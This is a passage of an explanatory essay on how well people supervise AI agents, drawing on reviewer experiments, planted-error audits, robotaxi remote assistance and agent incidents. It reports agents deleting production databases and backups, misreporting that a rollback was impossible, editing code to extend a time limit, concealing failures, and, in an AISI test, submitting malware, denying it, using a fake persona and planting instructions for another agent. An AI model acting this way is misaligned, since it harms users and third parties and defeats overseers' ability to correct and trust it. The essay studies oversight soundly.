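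None of these studies varied how reliable the agent was, so they cannot show that reliability itself makes users check less. Dell'Acqua did vary it in a hiring experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. He randomly assigned them to receive AI recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, or to receive no recommendations, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was.

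The table gives results for the last 32 applications, after a practice period and with adjustments for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

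Recruiters randomly assigned the better of the two imperfect AIs followed its advice more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those assigned the weaker one. Because the assignment was random, this is causal evidence that better advice reduces effort. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI made people work harder than they would have without AI, perhaps because they had to decide when to believe it.

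Some of that extra effort decreased with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the no-AI group in the first half of the main task, but only about 8 seconds longer in the second. Their accuracy advantage over that group barely changed, so they may have become more efficient rather than careless.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the better AI, but the difference was well within chance. It reached borderline significance only on a measure that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also described one AI as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the AIs' accuracy. Collins has more confidence in the findings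 on time and effort.

Collins also observes that recruiters would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted everything the better AI recommended, but their own judgement lowered this to 74 per cent. They put in less effort than the other group and still overruled the AI too often. This weakens the lesson that people should always be kept more alert, at least where the machine is more accurate than they are and all mistakes are equally serious.

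Dell'Acqua's mathematical model helps explain why less checking isn't always a failure. In the model, a recruiter uses the AI's signal to estimate the probability that a candidate is good, then either follows the signal or spends effort *C* investigating to be certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating makes sense only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. More accurate signals put more candidates outside that range.

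Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2. The model's formulas imply that a recruiter investigates 60 per cent of candidates when the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent when it is right 85 per cent of the time. The recruiter then catches 73 per cent of the AI's mistakes, down from 84 per cent. The final error rate is still about 4 per cent in both cases, because the better AI makes fewer mistakes.

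The model assumes that investigation always gives the right answer and that all errors are equally bad. With a coding agent, one deleted database can outweigh hundreds of saved minutes, so a user who checks less as the agent improves may still be complacent.

### Data that would separate the readings

Anthropic's August experiment counted the prompts a tester had answered in a session, not the months they had worked with agents. Its February study measured experience but not how many dangerous actions users missed. Combining the two designs would give a much better test. Researchers could insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions at random points while new and experienced users work on their own projects, keeping the agent and task difficulty constant.

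| Measurement | If users become complacent | If users supervise better |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for serious actions, counting both refusals and interruptions | Falls with experience | Stays level or rises |
| Timing of interruptions | Often after the damage | Usually before an action that cannot be undone |
| Response when the agent becomes less reliable | Checking stays low | Checking soon increases |
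| Choice of what to check | Little difference between risky and routine actions | Much more checking of risky actions |

The study would have to follow the same people for months and include those who stopped using the agent. It would need to record how often participants stopped harmless actions, since a user who interrupts constantly will catch some dangerous actions by luck. Users who auto-approve no longer see prompts, so their imitation dangerous action would have to appear while the agent works, with enough time for an attentive person to stop it.

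## Missed errors in finished work and attempts to measure a reviewer's attention

A driver who looks up in time can see a stopped car, but a programmer can read every line of an agent's code and still miss an error, because the error may be a mismatch with a requirement written somewhere else.

Suppose a gym asks an agent to write a function that calculates what each member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled payments, but the agent's version also ignores refunds. The code runs, passes a basic test, and gives the right total for every member who has never had a refund. To find the defect, someone has to think to check refunds, then either test one or trace how the code handles it.

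*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this defect and five others to test how well programmers review a coding agent's work.

### What users remembered about their own checking

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it closely. Some had done so deliberately because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had not looked closely. One of them said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

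Several interviewees stayed busy without evaluating the agent's work. One described long exchanges in which their messages amounted to "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had not worked. Another watched YouTube while the agent coded. Many judged the code by whether it ran.

Interviews with twelve people can't show how common such lapses are, and people can't recall errors they never discovered. But the interviews gave reason to test whether people find unflagged errors and whether they check more carefully after a visible failure.

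### Thirty-six programmers, six tasks each

The experiment's final sample was 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In every task the agent wrote one function, and the participant could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run automatic checks. Participants could hand in the code only after it passed these checks. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

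| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that exposes the problem |

Each round contained one task of each kind. The task order varied between participants but was the same in both of a participant's rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

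Participants readily identified the visible failures but resolved the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to separate good reviews from bad ones.

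Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An agent can also write tests and explanations for its own code, but the reviewer then has to judge those too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 49 per cent of the time, with similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

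### How the reviews failed

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something to evaluate the code beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got, and their counts cover all 43 failures.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
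| Tested a particular risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The most common failure was a check that could not have found the problem. In the billing task, rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code would not necessarily expose the missing refunds. A test with a cancelled payment sounds thorough but might not expose them either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose them, because the total should be zero.

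The five participants who produced the evidence but misread it are most like the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the hazard. A larger group never produced the evidence. Their failure has no close equivalent in driving, because a driver can see a stopped car without having to devise an experiment.

Complacency after a run of good work can't explain much of this result. The agent's code was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Low stakes may have mattered more. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work.

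The 39 per cent average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved the billing defect in nine of 12 attempts. They resolved another defect in only one of 12, where the agent had merged back-to-back classes in the same room because it treated a class starting at the moment another ended as an overlap.

Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. After failing a task they thought they had done well, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Feedback may help, but all the participants received it, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

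### Does a visible failure wake people up?

Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 per cent) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. A visible failure appears to make people briefly more vigilant, and a single success appears to end the effect. Dissanayake and colleagues offer that reading as suggestive.

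The evidence for it is very weak. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.046). Some defects were much harder than others, and only two of the six appeared in both groups. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty, but the adjustment can't correct for much with so few people.

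The size of the drop is also hard to explain. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects they met before the visible failure in a round. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect then wears off, their success rate should return to about 39 per cent. There is no obvious reason for it to fall to 9 per cent. The counts may also be off by one. The overall rate reported for silent defects after a visible failure, 40 per cent of 35 tasks, implies 14 successes, but the two groups contain 13. One more success in the smaller group would double its rate to 18 per cent.

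### Gaze, heartbeat and silence at the keyboard

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data, so the study also tested whether sensors like those in cars could detect a poor review.

The heart and breathing measures did not reliably separate successes from failures. They mainly showed participants growing calmer as the session went on.

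Gaze gave more promising but inconsistent results. Across all silent-defect tasks, people who resolved the defect moved their eyes less often and in smaller jumps. Dissanayake and colleagues also compared the two reviews by each of the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other. In that comparison, the differences in eye jumps were not statistically significant, and the difference in how often the gaze came to rest reversed direction. The original pattern may have reflected differences between people more than differences between careful and careless reviews. The analysis covered the general rhythm of eye movements, so tracking which lines a reviewer reads might still work better.

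Two simpler measures did differ by outcome. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also went without typing for 62 per cent of the time when they resolved a defect, compared with 43 per cent when they did not. Typing speed, deletions and mouse movement did not differ by outcome. Participants may have spent the pauses reading and thinking.

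Neither measure would make a reliable alarm. Someone who finds a defect then spends time repairing it, so part of the extra time comes from the repair. A fixed minimum time would also be misleading, because the defects differed. Participants spent about 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which almost everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, which most people passed.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The 16 people who caught the defect on one task and missed it on another rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people revealed little about who had checked more.

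These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to adapt driver monitoring to software review. A car's camera can detect when a driver isn't looking at the road, where the danger often is, but a reviewer who misses a silent defect may be looking at the screen the whole time. A monitor that required regular activity would be worse, because successful reviewers stopped typing more often. It would interrupt them while they were thinking and reward activity meant only to satisfy the monitor, much like nudging a steering wheel to silence an alert.

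### Watch mode

OpenAI has nevertheless built something close to driver monitoring. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes "watch mode" in Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. On certain sites, such as email services, the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and resumed when they came back. According to *Introducing Operator*, this close supervision would allow users to "directly catch any potential mistakes." The system card reports that in a test of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the agent had made 13 mistakes, five of them to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person.

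Unlike a car on a motorway, the agent can simply stop when nobody is watching. But watch mode establishes only that someone is present. A user can keep the page open while looking at a phone, or watch the agent address an email without noticing that the recipient is wrong. The system card describes how watch mode works but doesn't report how often people using it catch errors.

Pausing an agent when its user stops watching takes away much of the reason for having one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes this kind of pause in the company's browser, on bank websites and similar sites. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, a reporter asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of emails and saw a warning that it would work only while the tab was in view. The reporter complains that this "kind of ruined the point", which was to do other things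 in the meantime.

Watch mode carried over from Operator to ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. OpenAI's newer Dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer, rely on other checks, since users can hardly be required to keep a window open for an agent that works all day. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set in advance and a separate check before an agent acts.

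### Review times, refusals and questions

An employer could look for signs of poor reviewing in existing records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking three things. Review time may be a warning sign if it falls while approvals stay constant, or if it doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another possible warning sign is a decline over time in the override rate, which is how often a reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposes. The third is whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise.

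Review time is the best-supported measure of a reviewer's attention, because time on task correlated with success in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. It would have to be compared with the same person's time on similar work, because people and tasks differ so much. Even then, a reviewer may get faster by becoming more skilled, as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done.

The override rate, like the approval rate for permission prompts, depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. If an agent's work needs correction in 10 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches half of them, the override rate is 5 per cent. If a better agent needs correction in only 4 per cent of cases and the reviewer still catches half, the rate drops to 2 per cent. It would also drop to 2 per cent if the agent stayed the same and the reviewer caught only one error in five.

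Counting questions or extra checks would have been a poor way to find the failed reviews in the Python experiment. A rule that flagged every review with no extra check would have caught six of the 43 failures. A check helped only if it could expose the particular defect. Dissanayake and colleagues could judge that because they had inserted the defect themselves. In ordinary work, nobody knows where the defect is, or whether there is one.

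An audit avoids this problem by having someone re-examine past decisions with more time. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. This can reveal real errors of kinds nobody anticipated, as it did with the fruit-fly data in the biology laboratory. But the auditor can miss a silent defect too, and may find it only after the code is in use.

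### Planted errors at the airport

The other method is to plant errors deliberately, so that their locations are known. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to scans of passengers' belongings and record whether the security officer notices them. Many countries require this.

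Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three reasons for inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so adding fake threats may keep officers looking. Officers also get feedback, which they would otherwise almost never receive, and the airport gets a score for each officer. Under EU rules, many airports take officers with low scores off screening until they have had more training and passed a test.

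Officers at the European airport in the study detected 88 per cent of the projected threats, far more than the programmers' 39 per cent. But a projected gun is at least visible, and officers train to recognise it.

The figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and judged 34 per cent unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that officers might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons.

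They still consider the method useful, partly because officers who score well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test. The score is therefore better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real bombs they would miss. Their study measured how realistic the images were, so it doesn't show how much the practice improves the detection of real threats.

### Planted errors in code

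Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tried planted errors with 55 students in an introductory programming course. Their tool, Clover, suggested code one line at a time while the students worked on a problem. Occasionally it suggested a line that was deliberately wrong for what the student was doing, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up. Students who accepted the line failed the check. The researchers did not tell students about the planted errors in advance, because knowing would have defeated the purpose.

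Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keypress failed far more of the checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, but it is partly that high because accepting a planted suggestion counted as failing a check. The time students spent looking at suggestions was only weakly correlated with passing (0.26).

Failing the checks also correlated only weakly (−0.17) with passing the program's tests. One reason may be that some students accept a line quickly, run the program, and correct it later. Clover counted an immediate correction as a rejection, but a student who fixed the line after running the program had already failed the check. Because a planted error measures checking at only one moment, it can miss people who check at other times.

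Hutchison and colleagues planted single wrong lines, which are easier to create than a convincing flaw in a large piece of finished work. An employer who wanted to score reviewers on catching silent defects would face at least three more difficulties.

The first difficulty is choosing the defects, because a reviewer who happened to get the billing defect would look far better than an equally good reviewer who got the timetable defect.

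Measuring one person also takes many planted errors. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 39 per cent, a score based on ten planted errors has a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points. Using 100 would reduce the margin to about ±10 points, but at one a week that would take nearly two years, and both the reviewer and the agent will have changed by then. Airports can collect data much faster. For example, the airport in the study showed each of its stored threats about 376 times on average in a year.

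The company also needs a reliable way to remove planted defects that the reviewer misses, before customers use the product. If the reviewer is going to run the code, the defect has to be in it, whereas a projected gun exists only on the officer's screen.

Even a good set of planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures people tend to notice and limit its own to those they are likely to miss. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, such as by fabricating files. A reviewer's score on planted errors would reveal little about how well they catch errors that had, in effect, been selected for being hard to see.

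Planting errors may be worthwhile because it gives reviewers a reason to look carefully, whatever its value as a measurement. Suppose one piece of finished work in 200 contains a serious silent defect, and the company plants a defect in one in 20. Reviewers then have something to find in about one piece in 18, eleven times as often as without planting. The participant who suspected a trap in the Python tasks responded to the same incentive. The drawback is that ten of every eleven defects are fake, and the time reviewers spend on those only builds the habit of looking.

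### What monitoring does to the people monitored

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. An employer could collect review times and missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, then use them to decide who gets promoted. Gaze and heart recordings would be more intrusive, and the Python experiment gives an employer little reason to collect them.

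They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who knows that the company tracks review time can leave the file open while doing something else. If the company tracks overrides, the reviewer can reject a few harmless changes, and if it counts questions, they can ask the agent whether it is sure. These actions improve the reviewer's record but don't make them more likely to notice a missing refund.

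Tests that use planted errors are harder to pass without some real checking, provided the planted errors look like real ones. Keeping them secret helps only until a reviewer gets feedback on one and learns that there are others. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If reviewers can also lose their jobs over a low score, they have a strong incentive to learn what the company's planted errors look like, just as an airport officer might learn to spot a floating gun.

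## Differences between road and software that change the supervisor's task

The programmers who missed silent defects could stop, rerun the code and think, which a driver on a motorway cannot do. Such differences affect which lessons from driving apply to agents. Some make supervising an agent easier than supervising a partially automated car, but more make it harder.

| Difference | Level 2 driver | Agent's user | User's job compared with the driver's |
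|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Has seconds to react | Can often answer later | Easier, if the agent stops first |
| Reversibility | Cannot undo a crash | Can undo many changes | Easier, if a working backup exists |
| Numbers | Supervises one car | May supervise several agents | Harder |
| Competence | Can usually drive | May be unable to do or judge the task | Harder outside the user's own field |
| Who bears the harm | The driver and others on the road | Often customers or strangers | Probably harder |
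| Purpose | Misuses the car by doing something else | Uses the agent in order to do something else | Harder |
| View of the work | Sees the road directly | Often relies on the agent's account | Harder |

### Time to answer

A permission prompt has no deadline, so an agent's user can go to lunch and answer it afterwards. In this respect the user's job is easier than the driver's, provided that the agent stops before it does anything dangerous.

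Agents don't always stop to let a supervisor intervene. In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the company lost its live database and backups and had a 30-hour outage. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted both with a single request to the company's cloud provider. A user watching the log would have been no better off than a driver, because they would have had to recognise the danger before the agent sent that request.

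### Undoing a mistake

Developers usually keep code under version control, which lets them restore earlier versions of each file. If an agent breaks the online shop's payment code and the developer notices before releasing it, restoring the old version takes a few minutes. A user who can undo mistakes this way can reasonably check less than a driver, who can't undo a crash, because undoing a mistake limits the harm that checking could prevent.

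Live data are harder to protect. In July 2025, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

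Lemkin first learned about his options from the agent that had caused the damage, so he could easily have treated a reversible loss as permanent. He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's answers. Replit's chief executive announced that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback, changes that both help even users who aren't paying attention.

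PocketOS had backups, but its agent could delete them too. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the company eventually got its data back, but warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot's own account. Recovering the data did not undo the outage. A backup also cannot recall an email sent to the wrong person or private data that strangers have already copied.

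### One user and several agents

A driver supervises one car. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen describes a common arrangement in which one developer supervises a fleet of agents, each of which may present a plan of 50 lines or more for approval. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

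If each agent needs three minutes of its user's attention every 20 minutes, six agents take up 18 of those minutes, and a seventh brings the total to 21. The user then has to let agents wait, read faster or approve without reading. Even with fewer agents, the user has to remember what each one was doing when switching between them, and so can lose situation awareness without looking away from the screen.

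Mistakes can also arise between agents. Passi and Singh note that one agent may pass incomplete information to another or fail to ask for something it needs. Each agent's log could look reasonable on its own, so the user would have to compare the logs to find the problem.

Supervising several agents may at least keep a user busy enough to avoid boredom, which is a problem for drivers. But Friedrichsen does not report how many errors people miss as the number of agents grows, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

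### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also have people who each support many vehicles, so their work is in some ways a closer parallel to supervising agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's fleet as 3,000 cars, rather than the 2,000 in DSHR's account. With about 70 assistants on duty, each supports about 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress (2026).

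Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they organise this work, and his office published replies from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Waymo and others. According to Waymo's reply, a car's request for help goes to an available person certified for that type of question. That person usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to take a request from another car. Waymo adds that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

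When a May Mobility car proposes a driving choice outside its pre-approved behaviour, an assistant can approve it, which is very similar to answering an agent's permission prompt. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

The car handles emergencies itself. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it braked without human help. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant acted only afterwards, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

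A supervisor who only answers a system's questions doesn't have to watch it constantly, but can still answer wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

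The question was clear, and because the car was stationary, the assistant did not have to respond in a split second as a driver might. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the error. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car that asks a question because it is unsure is poorly placed to recognise a wrong answer, and so is an AI agent that asks its user for the same reason.

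One error is weak evidence of how reliable remote assistants are. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

Remote assistants also work under much stricter conditions than most users of AI agents. Waymo bans personal devices on its operations floor, tests assistants on each type of request, withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake and requires them to recertify every six months. The assistants' job is to answer questions, whereas an agent's user typically has other work and hasn't had to pass a test.

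### Judging work the user cannot do

Most people who supervise a Level 2 car could drive it themselves, but someone may use a coding agent because they cannot write code. The owner of an online shop, for example, might approve a change to the payment system without being able to read the code. Experts can have the same difficulty at the edge of their field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

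How serious this problem is depends on the type of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software can often be checked automatically, so errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and a long-range plan has no known right answer to compare it with. The shop's owner can at least make a test purchase, but a person without legal training has no equally easy way to test a contract.

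A user who starts out competent may also lose skill. Many Level 2 drivers still steer by hand on part of each trip, but a developer whose agent writes all the code gets no practice writing it. Someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill. Besides studies of declining skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models, but this is weak evidence that an experienced programmer will forget how to review code. Loss of skill is a plausible risk for agents' users, but it is still uncertain how much they would lose and how quickly.

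Friedrichsen thinks companies may put off addressing the problem because they still have enough experienced experts. One remedy is for supervisors to do the work themselves regularly, but that uses up time the agent was supposed to save. Companies can also train people with simulated failures, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has anticipated, so trainers have to teach general strategies. Friedrichsen adds that directing agents is a separate skill, similar to leading people, and has not yet seen anyone trained in it.

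Users of agents can get a second opinion, which is one advantage they have over drivers. The shop's owner can ask a programmer or another AI model to examine the change before approving it.

### Who bears the harm

A Level 2 driver who misses a hazard risks their own life as well as other people's. An agent's user more often risks money, data or reputation, and much of the damage may fall on others. PocketOS's outage, for example, disrupted its customers' businesses as well as its own.

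Software supervisors don't face the physical danger that drivers do, and people may check less carefully when they have less to lose. One participant in the Python experiment said they would check more in serious work. But personal danger doesn't guarantee attention, so its absence may matter less than it first appears. The Tempe operator was sitting in the test car while a television show played on their phone.

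Employers can raise the stakes by holding users responsible for an agent's mistakes. Passi and Singh argue that this works only if users also have the time, authority and expertise to intervene. Without these, the threat of blame makes users worry about mistakes they can't prevent.

### Doing something else

Using a phone while supervising a Level 2 car is misuse, but people often hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company promised that the agent would handle "complex tasks from start to finish" and told users, "you're always in control". They argue that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

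An agent is meant to free its user to do other things, as a Level 4 car frees its passenger to read a book, but the user often has duties like those of a Level 2 driver. That makes it harder to insist on attention. Pausing an agent whenever its user looks away works against the agent's purpose, whereas locking out a distracted driver enforces the car's intended use.

This difference also limits what researchers can learn by measuring distraction. In the Volvo studies, time spent on a phone was evidence that the driver was not doing the job properly. An agent's user can spend an hour on other work and still supervise well if they examine the important decisions before the agent acts on them.

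### The agent's account of its own work

A driver can see the road through the windscreen whatever the car's display shows, but an agent's user often relies on text that the agent wrote, as Lemkin did when he asked about the rollback.

This text can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Friedrichsen describes plans of up to several hundred lines, written in a completely confident tone, in which one bad step is easy to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An agent may also conceal failures, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

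A final result may also not show how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who looked only at the results could easily have missed this.

Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in material that an agent will read. The agent may then follow them while its user believes it is doing the assigned task. To notice this, the user would have to examine what the agent read and did, not just its summary.

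An agent's log can record every command it ran, which gives the user a kind of evidence that drivers lack. But the user needs a reason to open the log and time to read it.

### A student who stopped a malicious change

In 2026, an outside reviewer caught a harmful code change even though an agent tried to mislead him. The agent was in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters, so the test did not represent ordinary use.

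In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a real network scanner with public code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had mistakenly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would help it reach its target in the test.

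Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the hidden malware and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of an invented German engineer, to support that claim and press for approval. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. myNetwork's developer rejected the change for security reasons. SC Media reports that Demir also found an instruction the agent had planted for the developer's coding agent.

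Demir was in a very different position from someone supervising their own agent. He had not asked for the change, so he had nothing to gain from its approval. Finding a problem was useful to him because he had gone to GitHub, which hosts the project, to improve his portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. He also thought he was dealing with a human hacker, which gave him a reason to distrust the reassurances.

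He also had the skill to recognise the malware and a way to test it without relying on the agent's claims. Lemkin similarly recovered his database once he stopped relying on what the agent had told him. The project's rules helped too, because an outsider's change could not take effect until the developer accepted it. One case can't show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether the developer would have refused the change without Demir's warning.

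The incident shows that human checking can work, but not how often it does. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found no evidence of real-world harm, so the incident was not the one failed attack among many that succeeded. But few of the runs led to an attempt that a human reviewer had to judge. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The people running the test were not watching closely enough to stop the agent. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, days after the first unsanctioned actions. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) reports that it has since worked extensively on monitoring and isolating its tests.

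### Whether slower work escapes the driving problem

The slower pace of office work only partly avoids the driver's problem. Friedrichsen accepts that people who supervise AI in office work usually have longer to respond than an operator in an industrial plant, who may have only seconds to prevent an accident. The article quotes Bainbridge's remark that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Demir's investigation is a good example of this.

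But people do not always use the time they have. Anthropic's testers could have studied each prompt before answering, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. A complacent user sees nothing to investigate and clicks "yes". Slower work therefore helps with the problem that drivers have little time to react, but not with complacency.

Friedrichsen also argues that employers may take the extra time away. If a company expects AI to produce work far faster than humans can, its supervisors have to understand the work at that speed too. Stress makes this harder because it reduces people's capacity for careful analysis.

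Suppose a developer would need two hours to write a change, while an agent needs 10 minutes and a careful review takes 40 minutes. Using the agent and reviewing its work carefully still saves more than an hour. But if the employer expects a finished change every 15 minutes, the developer can't spend 40 minutes on each review. The employer could relax that deadline, but a driver cannot get more time to react to a hazard that is already close.

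## How much safety an inattentive supervisor adds

A developer who has time for only a quick review will miss more of an agent's mistakes, but a better agent also makes fewer of them. A better system can still be more dangerous than a worse one because people stop watching it, as Koopman's stop-sign example suggests, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

### When an improvement backfires

Let *f* be the automation's failure rate and *c* the supervisor's catch rate. The supervisor misses a share 1 − *c* of the failures, so the rate of uncaught failures is

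*f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a new version of an agent takes one dangerous action in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Its users relax and now catch only 10 per cent of the dangerous actions. Whether they are worse off depends on what share they caught before.

| Catch rate with the old version | Uncaught per 1,000 actions, old version | Catch rate with the new version | Uncaught per 1,000 actions, new version |
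|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 95% | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

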